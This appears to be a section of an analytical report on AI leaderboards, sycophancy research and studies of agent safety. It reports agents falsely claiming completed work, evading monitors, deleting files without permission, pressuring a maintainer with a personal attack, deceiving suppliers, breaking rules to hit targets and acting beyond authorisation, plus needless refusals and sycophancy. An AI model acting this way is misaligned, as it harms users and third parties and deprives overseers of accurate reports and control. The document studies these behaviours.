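The agent gap of 7.5 percentage points is probably more reliable. If one week's sessions were spread evenly over the 18 models, each would get about 7,100. If only a tenth of those produced a verdict on a given yes-or-no signal, the margin of error would be at most 3.7 points per model and 5.2 points for the difference between two models, even if averaging several signals didn't reduce the error. The calculation fits the command-line signal less well, because that signal counted retries instead of recording yes or no, but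 the gap is wide enough to allow for some additional error. So GPT-5.4 very likely did better as an agent on this site, while the two models were nearly level in text.

This doesn't make GPT-5.4 the better agent everywhere, because agent rankings also disagree with each other. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports results for a different agent benchmark, APEX-Agents, on which Gemini 3.5 Flash came first at 49.6% ± 3.9 and GPT-5.5 fourth at 38.4% ± 3.9. The 11.2-point gap is about twice its margin of error, though Gemini 3.5 Flash's 4.6-point lead over second-placed Claude Fable 5 is within the margin of 5.7. In Agent Arena's first ranking, GPT-5.5 came first and Gemini 3.5 Flash tenth, about 10 points behind. The effort settings weren't identical, but these two agent rankings from the same month disagreed at least as sharply as the text and agent rankings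 did.

### Differences within agent work

Ranks also vary by task within Agent Arena. In August, Arena split the sessions into code, office work and more general "chat" jobs such as creative writing and everyday research. Claude Opus 4.7 (High) was eighth overall but third for chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well on code but ranked more than twenty places lower on chat.

Even 1.79 million sessions across 49 models, an average of about 37,000 per model, were not enough to settle the order of the top three. On 13 August, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 (High) at +12.19%, Claude Fable 5 (High) at +12.01% and Claude Opus 5 (Max) at +11.95%. If every session had produced a verdict on all five signals, and the errors were independent, the 0.24-point gap between first and third would still be within the range expected from chance.

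### Text and coding ranks on the same day

The text ranking and the new Coding Index both have lists dated 22 November 2026, so the comparison doesn't mix different months. The table shows the models that ranked in the top fifteen on both lists at the same effort setting, plus the runner-up in text. The text figures are from Arena and the coding figures from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026).

| Model | Text rating and rank | Coding Index and rank |
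|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 (1st) | 1,291 (7th) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 (2nd) | below 15th |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 (3rd) | 1,327 (4th, preliminary) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 (5th) | 1,315 (5th) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 (8th) | 1,487 (1st) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 (9th) | 1,263 (10th) |

A correlation from this table would mean very little, because the table has so few models and nearly all of them had to do well on both lists to be included. The subject alone doesn't explain the striking switch between Carbon and Fable 5.2, since Arena also ranked Carbon first in text votes on software prompts, where Fable 5.2 was outside the top fifteen. Answering a question about code and carrying out a coding job seem to require different strengths.

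Carbon's 25-point text lead over Fable 5.2 is uncertain because Fable 5.2 had joined the text list only three days earlier. If Fable 5.2 had little more than the minimum of 1,000 votes, its margin of error would be about 21 points and the margin of error on the difference would be about 23, so the lead would be close to the limit of what chance could produce.

Coding Index points aren't Elo points, so Fable's 196-point lead over Carbon can't be converted into a win rate. But it can be roughly compared with net improvement, because seven models have both a Coding Index score and an overall net improvement on an earlier list from Arena. Across those models, one percentage point of net improvement corresponds to about 13 or 14 index points, so Fable's lead would be 14 or 15 percentage points. Chance could explain a gap that large only if each model had fewer than about 100 scored sessions. Such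 low counts are very unlikely, even though Fable 5.2 had been on Agent Arena for only 11 days, because the index covers more than a million sessions and 69 models.

By the same conversion, the 2-point gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) in third place and Gemini 4 Neon in fourth corresponds to about 0.15 percentage points. Telling the two models apart with a yes-or-no signal would take more than 800,000 scored sessions for each.

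Fable's lead over Carbon is much smaller on task completion alone. Fable came second with 1,338, behind Sonnet 5.5 (Max) at 1,346, and Carbon scored 1,293. If the index is a plain average of the four signal scores, task completion accounts for only about 11 of the 196 points between Fable and Carbon, and praise, corrections and command-line errors account for the rest. Fable's median coding task also cost $33.11 and took an hour, against $2.17 and 17 minutes for Carbon. A company that mainly wants finished jobs might reasonably choose Carbon, even though Fable ranks higher for coding.

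Agent Arena's results may also change when a company runs the same models in a different harness, the program that gives an agent its tools and carries out its commands. In September, Arena tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding and found that the harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

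## Factual accuracy and flattery

Voters in a text battle may not notice a model's false statements, because many people ask about things they don't already know. Voters can even reward a model for a fault, such as telling them they are right when they aren't.

### How Arena checks claims

On 14 July 2026, Arena published a study of how often the answers in its battles are true, and added an optional ranking that takes the results into account. It sampled about 130,000 battles from its text leaderboard and 40,000 from its search leaderboard, where models can search the web. An automated system split each answer into individual claims and kept only those that were objective, unambiguous and possible to check online. For example, a claim about the default setting of a programming function would be kept, while an opinion about the president or a detail in a made-up story would be excluded.

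AI agents with web search then estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena calibrated these estimates against a set of verified claims, so that about 80% of the claims rated at 80% should be true. The audit covered over 2 million claims, 1.3 million from text battles and 700,000 from search battles. Text answers averaged five claims each and search answers nearly ten. An estimated 87% of the text claims and 89% of the search claims were true. The two-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of searching, because Arena sends different prompts to the two leaderboards. Accuracy was highest in mathematics and lowest in legal and government topics.

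### Combining accuracy with votes

For each sampled battle, Arena averages the probabilities within each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the "factuality battle", and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits a single rating per model to the votes and the factuality results together, by minimising:

total penalty = (1 − w) × penalty on votes + w × penalty on factuality results

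Both penalties are the usual Bradley-Terry ones, and the factuality weight *w* defaults to 25%. Arena also adds a small term that discourages extreme ratings.

With only two models, and each penalty averaged over its own battles, the fitted chance of winning is almost exactly a weighted average of the vote and factuality results. Suppose model A wins 55% of the votes against model B but scores 40% on factuality. The combined figure is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40% = 51.25%, so A's lead shrinks from 35 rating points to 9. A model that leads by 7 rating points in votes would lose its whole lead with a factuality score of 47%.

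Some answers contain nothing to check, so Arena needs rules for them.

| Answers with checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | The more truthful answer wins |
| Only one, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false on the whole | The answer with the claims loses |
| Neither (about 24% of text battles) | Arena leaves the battle out |

A model never loses a factuality battle by making no claims, so Arena relies on the votes to punish models that avoid saying anything useful. Arena explains in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) that a 25% weight on factuality is enough to keep inaccurate models from the top, while a higher weight would give too much influence to checks that are "very pedantic".

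### Popular models are only slightly more accurate

Arena found a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, and called the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. This evidence is more direct than a comparison with an outside benchmark, because the answers checked for accuracy came from the same battles that people voted on.

As the weight on factuality grows, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. Most open models also fall, except some from Mistral and Tencent.

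A model can fall even if it is more accurate than average. If the correlation between votes and factuality were 0.2, models two standard deviations above average in votes would, on average, be only 0.4 above average in factuality, so most popular models would fall as the weight on factuality grew. OpenAI's rise is therefore more informative than Anthropic's fall.

Preference scores have climbed over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models have become steadily more factual. The Gemini 2.5 models remain the most factual in Google's line, although later Gemini models are more popular. Grok 4.1 was much less factual than the Grok 4 of July 2025, but later versions recovered some of the loss. A developer's newest and best-liked model may therefore be less accurate than the one it replaced.

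### How much the method shapes the result

Chance error in the factuality scores probably isn't the main reason for the weak correlation. If the text claims were spread evenly over some 400 models, each model would have about 3,000, enough to measure its share of true claims to within little more than one percentage point. Even if half the variation in factuality scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would still be measured as about 0.57. Range restriction could weaken the correlation further if the audit covered mostly strong models.

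Bias in the checkers is a bigger worry, because checking more claims doesn't remove it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares AI judges' labels with human ones. When asked to assess "faithfulness", which usually means sticking to a source, the judges often labelled answers hallucinated when people considered them factually correct. GPT-5.4 did this most and Claude Opus 4.7 least. Asking the judges about factual correctness instead generally brought their labels closer to the human ones.

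Arena's calibration should correct this kind of strictness on average. But it wouldn't help if the checkers were stricter about exact figures than vague statements, because models that give exact figures would still be penalised. A checker may also share the blind spots of the model it checks. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that much of AI judges' apparent preference for their own answers can come from questions the judges got wrong. Searching the web should reduce this problem, since the checker doesn't have to rely on memory.

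The filter for checkable claims excludes some serious falsehoods. Arena gives the example of a model that says all the tests passed when it didn't run any, which no one could refute by consulting a website. An answer can also mislead by leaving out an important fact, even if every claim in it is true.

A model would gain little from the lenient treatment of silence. If it never made a checkable claim, it would tie with truthful opponents and beat the few whose claims were mostly false, so its factuality score would be only a little above 50%. Making one very safe claim per answer would work better. If each claim in a typical five-claim answer has an independent 87% chance of being true, the whole answer is free of errors only half the time (0.87⁵ = 0.50). The model with one safe claim would tie with the error-free answers and beat the others, for a score of up to 75%. At the default weight,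 it could then match its rivals overall with just 42% of the votes. The scoring therefore favours saying less, although voters would probably give such thin answers less than 42% of their votes.

Arena also chose the scale of the factuality results, stretching it until the results vary as much as people's votes do. Votes are mostly outright wins and losses, so fairly modest differences in accuracy must count as nearly outright wins. This choice of scale has little effect on the weak correlation, but it does affect how far a model rises or falls.

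A different test can rank the developers differently. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of questions correctly from memory, against 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Google made both the benchmark and the winning model, and all three models are older than the newest ones in Arena's study. A model that declines a question gets no credit for accuracy on Google's benchmark, whereas Arena counts this as a tie at worst. Arena's finding that votes don't track accuracy closely is therefore more secure than its ranking of developers.

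### Whether voters check citations

*Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on answers with web sources and found that citations supporting a claim raised an answer's chance of winning (coefficient 0.29). Irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These voters seem to have rewarded the presence of sources without reading them closely.

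Researchers who vote on answers about scientific literature are more careful. According to *SciArena* (2025), they clearly prefer citations that are relevant and attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes by 102 researchers, who could access the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely to. In a second, much smaller set of votes by PhD holders and students, answers lost support when their citations didn't match their reference lists.

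So votes can reflect accuracy when the voters know the subject and have the sources at hand. The comparison doesn't show whether knowledge or access to sources matters more, and the two groups of voters also asked different questions.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them when it shouldn't. Arena's factuality check misses much of this behaviour, because no website can settle whether a user's business plan is good or whether they were right in a family argument. Voters can also be poor judges of sycophancy, since the person being flattered decides which answer wins.

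OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed that relying on users' reactions can make a model more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes made together, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

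Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Such trials measure thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial liked it.

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

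The episode is good evidence that people in a trial can prefer a model that its developer soon judges unfit for use. It is weaker evidence that the clicks caused the change. OpenAI says they probably did, but it changed several things at once, and it also says that ChatGPT's memory of past chats made sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Experiments on whether people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, comparing sycophantic replies about personal conflicts with replies that didn't take the user's side. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and rated its answers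 higher. An earlier version of the paper (2025) covers two experiments, and in both, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested a choice closer to the one leaderboard voters make. They had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice, which suggests that many people knew what they were choosing.

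More flattery doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model, each with different instructions. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the version told to be objective, 59.6% for the ordinary version with no special instructions, and 8.7% for the version told to be strongly sycophantic. In two user studies, about 400 people each used one version to discuss policies or improve their emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. With roughly 50 people per version in each study, a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation could easily have gone unnoticed. The ordinary version was also already fairly sycophantic, so it may have had most of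 the appeal that flattery can add.

### Flattery in leaderboard votes

The experiments made flattery strong and obvious, whereas ordinary battles often involve no opinion to agree with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for flattery in real votes in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user's claims, then checked whether the winning answer agreed more than the losing one. The grader matched human labels on inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time.

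| Votes | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

On Chatbot Arena, when two answers differed in how agreeable they were, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. Its win was often justified, since the gap in its favour was 14.2 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the general preference for agreement is weak and occurs mostly when agreement is appropriate.

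The last column is more troubling for Arena. When users made a moral claim that the grader considered invalid, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only categories with more than 100 cases, so the margin of error is at most about 19 points and chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and the more agreeable answers may have been better in other ways.

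A friendly tone also wins votes. In April 2025, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emoji, in addition to formatting, lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick. Tone isn't the same as flattery, though, and very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them.

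Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* separates the effect of flattery from the general strength of the models. Prolific, which recruits people for research, collected 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models from the public in Britain and the United States. Before controlling for each model's strength, being one standard deviation more sycophantic than the rival answer multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33. After controlling for it, the odds were multiplied by 1.12, equivalent to about 20 rating points. Doing more to achieve the user's goal had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 1.28, or 43 points.

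Removing the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence left the HUMAINE ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.99. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th, but the top four stayed in place. This suggests that these traits had little effect on the overall order of the models, though AI judges scored the flattery and Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that human judgements are valuable.

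If every model became more sycophantic by the same amount, the gaps between their ratings would stay the same, so a stable ranking can hide a problem that all the models share. Prolific found no sign that newer models are more sycophantic. But as models have become closer in quality, the share of votes decided by superficial features has risen from 6.6% towards 9%.

### From votes to training

Even a small preference for flattery can have a large effect if developers train on the votes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A setting called β limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(reward difference / β).

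If voters prefer the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers at odds of 1.12 to 1, the reward difference is ln 1.12, or 0.11. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.12¹⁰, or about 3.1. A chatbot that flattered people in 20% of cases would then do so in 44%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops a theory of how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then amplifies the bias in the chatbot's behaviour.

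Tests of real training stages give less support to this explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open models, using three benchmarks. Most of the sycophancy was present after the models had learned from example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A sycophantic model therefore needn't have learned the habit from votes. These were small models with fixed training recipes, though, so the results don't rule out a larger effect in a company that trains heavily on its users' clicks.

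Removing flattering examples from preference data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes experiments in which a model learned sycophancy from preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally.

Training on approval might also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge answers about long texts or computer programs. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, while people's approval rose only slightly or fell.

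This evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for the models to exploit. After correcting one experiment, they found no sign of the original effect. They concede that their evidence is partial, so it remains unclear whether ordinary preference training makes models better at defending wrong answers.

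## Safety-relevant behaviour of agents

A voter can read a flattering answer on the screen, but an AI agent's mistakes can be much harder to see. An agent asked to tidy a folder may report that the job is done, and the user may find out only weeks later that an important file is missing.

### Failures that users rarely see

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* estimates how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers used AI judges to look for two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 real transcripts, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from their own coding agents. "Overselling success" covers false or overconfident statements, such as declaring unfinished work complete or concealing an error. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. The judges found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and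 severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions.

If severe cases occur in 1.8% of sessions, a person who uses an agent 50 times has a 40% chance of never seeing one. Comparing models is even harder. If one model fails in 1% of sessions and another in 2%, a test needs about 2,300 sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somebody has to check every session carefully.

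Users often can't check whether an agent has done what it reports. *Agents of Chaos* documents eleven cases from two weeks in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that could run commands on a computer, sometimes trying to make them misbehave. In several cases, the agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report. The researchers selected the cases, so the paper shows that such behaviour can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

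Agents sometimes harm people other than their users. Anthropic (2026) describes a case involving matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. A leaderboard based on users' reactions would not include the maintainer's opinion.

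### How votes treat refusals

When a request is harmful, the person voting on the answers may be the one who wanted the harm. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, looked for refusals in nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds won significantly less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals due to a technical limitation. The penalty was smaller when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one about something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. Voters therefore seem to accept some refusals, although refusing loses votes on average.

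Refusing such requests probably has little effect on a model's overall rating, because they are rare. For a safety test in December 2026, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations, or about one in 245. If text battles contain the same share, and refusing turns an even chance of winning into a certain loss, a model that always refuses these requests loses 0.2 percentage points of its win rate, or 1.4 rating points.

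Needless refusals lower a model's rating more than proper ones do. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless prompts and loses all those battles, its win rate falls by one percentage point, or about 7 rating points. Votes therefore give developers a stronger reason to avoid needless refusals than to drop proper ones. Votes also provide very little information about which models refuse when they should.

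Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The harmless requests concern the same subjects as the harmful ones, so a model can't do well by avoiding every question about a subject such as computer security. Refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. If the weights were two to one, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 92.

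The index tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without extra safety filters. This is a fair way to estimate what a determined person could get out of each model, but a gap between closed and open models may partly reflect safety filters rather than the models' own behaviour.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, which it introduced on 8 October 2026, looks for failures in real agent sessions. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, the index focuses on three kinds:

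- unauthorised action, where the agent does something the user didn't ask for
- false attribution, where it credits a statement or fact to the wrong source
- deceptive completion, where it falsely claims to have finished the task.

An agent can mislead a user and still leave them satisfied, at least for a while. A research report with an invented source looks much like one with a real source, and a false claim of success may look better than an admission of failure.

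Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring of the 27 models in the first index, and reported that alignment was improving from one generation to the next. Even leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

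Real sessions have an important advantage over a prepared test, because an agent helping a stranger with a spreadsheet has less reason to treat the job as a test. Arena argued in its funding announcement that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model recognises that it is taking one.

The disadvantage of using real sessions is that many offer few opportunities to do damage. In one week of Agent Arena sessions, Arena found that 75.6% used at least one tool and 41.1% ran commands on the command line. If the index's 90,000 sessions were split evenly, each model would have about 3,300, of which about 1,400 would include commands if that week was typical. If a model deleted something without permission in 1% of those, Arena would see about 14 cases, with a 95% margin of roughly 7 either way. That is enough to identify a model that does this three times as often as its rivals, but not to rank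 models with similar rates.

These places aren't directly comparable with the text ranking, because the two lists cover different numbers of models. Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth of 27 models on the Alignment Index and fifth of 427 in the text ranking on 22 November, so its similar places don't show close agreement. A few isolated places also aren't enough to calculate a rank correlation.

Coding ranks suggest more strongly that models rank differently on alignment. On Arena's Coding Index of 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 at both of its listed effort settings was ahead of every OpenAI model. On the Alignment Index in October, several OpenAI models were near the top and Opus was sixth. Of the three models that Arena singled out for alignment, GPT-6.1 Sol was only 13th for coding at its highest effort setting, and Grok 4.7 was outside the top fifteen.

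The lists are six weeks apart, and newer models in the Coding Index pushed some of the October models down. But new arrivals can't explain the reversal between Opus 5.5 and the older OpenAI models. The best coding agents on Arena were probably not its best-behaved ones, although the two rankings may still agree broadly when they include weak or old models.

### Harmful requests to open-weight agents

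Arena published its first agent safety ranking on 3 December 2026. It covers deliberate misuse, which the Alignment Index largely leaves out. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes the method. Arena tested 15 open-weight models on 735 harmful requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, running each request five times per model. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection or access to real accounts. AI graders judged whether the models had actually helped.

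On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest rate, at 44.2%.

Chance can't explain differences this large. Each model was run five times on each of 735 requests. Repeated runs on one request are less informative than single runs on different requests, so a cautious estimate treats the sample as 735 cases per model instead of 3,675. Even then, the margins of error are about 1.4 percentage points for Inkling, 2 for Kimi and 3.6 for MiniMax.

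A person with bad intentions can simply try again. The models complied at least once in five attempts with an average of 28.8% of the requests, and MiniMax did so with 68.3%. That is a lot, but fewer than one would expect if MiniMax had the same 44.2% chance of complying with every request. In that case it would have given in at least once on 95% of them:

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ = 0.95

One model never complied with almost a third of the requests, so its refusals are much more dependable for some requests than for others. Across all the models, requests for help with fraud succeeded in 18.9% of runs and requests involving cyberattacks in 11.6%.

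An agent's first step was a good predictor of whether it would comply. Agents that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. The overall rate was 15%, so about half of all runs must have started with a tool. A model that is going to refuse has little need for tools, so the difference doesn't prove that making agents write something first would make them safer. 凤凰网科技 also reports that in 29.5% of cases the agent refused only after taking some action. A chat test that checks only the final text would count these as ordinary refusals.

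The sandbox test also can't fully separate caution from lack of skill. An agent that tries to write a phishing program and fails hasn't helped, so a weak model may look safer than it is. Thinking Machines' Inkling and Inkling-Small, apparently the generation before Inkling 2 Small, ranked 66th and 68th of 69 models on Arena's Coding Index in November. Lack of skill may explain some of Inkling 2 Small's low rate. It is less likely to explain the rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked 24th on the same index.

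These leaderboard places suggest no simple relation between coding rank and compliance, but there are too few of them for a meaningful correlation. If harmful requests make up 0.4% of text battles and complying always beats refusing, the whole difference between Inkling's 3.6% compliance rate and MiniMax's 44.2% would change the expected win rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, or a little over one rating point. Readers could not recover that difference from a text rating with any plausible number of votes.

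Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test closed models in the same way. Until it does, the 15% average is not evidence about GPT, Claude or Gemini. Closed models may have lower rates, judging by a separate tracker. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

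### When a target conflicts with the rules

Agents also break rules without any harmful request, because breaking them is the easiest way to reach a goal. ODCV-Bench, which Li, Fung and colleagues released in December 2025, tests this with 40 workplace scenarios in which a rule or ethical constraint stands in the way of the agent's performance target. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the result and another that only rewards it for doing so, which helps separate obedience from the agent's own choice to cheat.

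In the first results, from 12 models, violation rates ran from 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, with nine models between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro had entered Arena's text ranking in first place a month earlier, and Opus 4.5 was a few places below it. With about 80 cases per model, the margin of error on Gemini's rate is around 10 percentage points, so the gap between the two models is far too large to be due to chance. However, one pair of models, both since replaced by newer ones, doesn't show that popular models generally break more rules.

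A second finding from ODCV-Bench is more directly relevant to chat votes. When asked in a separate evaluation to judge what the agents had done, the models often recognised their own actions as unethical. If a voter asked such a model whether it is acceptable to falsify records, it would probably give a good answer. The voter would be rewarding the model's knowledge of ethics, but the same model might still falsify the records when it had a target to meet.

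Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes similar behaviour in newer models. Each model started with $500 and had one simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine. All three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made hiding duplicate shipments its written policy. The deception didn't reliably lead to high earnings, since GPT-6 Sol made an average of $14,428 and Opus made $9,235.

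Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best models on Arena's Alignment Index two weeks later. The two results don't contradict each other, because the index mostly counts ways of failing the user. In the vending machine business, the user would have profited from the deception at the suppliers' expense. Even a ranking designed to measure alignment may therefore be a poor predictor of behaviour when the harm falls on someone other than the user. The simulation may also have encouraged the models to treat the business as a game.

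Difficult tasks can have the same effect as targets. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions on the open internet. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. The institute hadn't expected anything so severe. An ordinary chat prompt would be unlikely to reveal this tendency, because the agents had to be capable enough to get that far and had to keep trying.

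Developers can reduce such behaviour quickly when they look for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test with difficult or impossible tasks, based on an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised goal in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A perfect score doesn't rule out future failures, since a model that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing, for example, 100 independent cases. But the drop from 48% is far too big to be luck, and a text rating would not have helped predict either figure.

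### Whether safe behaviour has a common cause

If models that behave well in one way tend to behave well in others, a leaderboard could predict some good behaviour that its voters never see. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of one's own). The scenarios put models under pressure with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and users who become more insistent over several turns. Human raters checked that the scenarios were realistic.

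Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. Petrova and Burden used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that explain many correlated scores, and found that a single general factor accounted for much of the pattern. They compare this factor to the general factor in human intelligence tests. A company that has measured a model's honesty under pressure can therefore make a better guess about its corrigibility.

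Correlations between qualities such as honesty and corrigibility help a preference leaderboard predict behaviour only if its votes reflect at least one of those qualities. Arena's factuality study suggests that they do so weakly, although factual accuracy isn't the same as honesty, since an honest model can be wrong. Suppose votes correlate at 0.2 with honesty, and honesty correlates at 0.7 with corrigibility. If honesty is the only link, the correlation between votes and corrigibility is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is too small to be useful for choosing a model.

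General capability may also link preference ratings to safety results. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined many models' scores on ordinary capability tests into one overall score per model, then measured how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including popular tests of truthfulness and knowledge of ethics. So did Chatbot Arena ratings, which some people treated as a measure of alignment. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability progress as safety progress.

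This pattern didn't hold for every benchmark. Some tests of bias had little relation to capability, and more capable models looked more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons because they knew more. The resulting advice was to prefer safety benchmarks on which capability alone doesn't improve scores.

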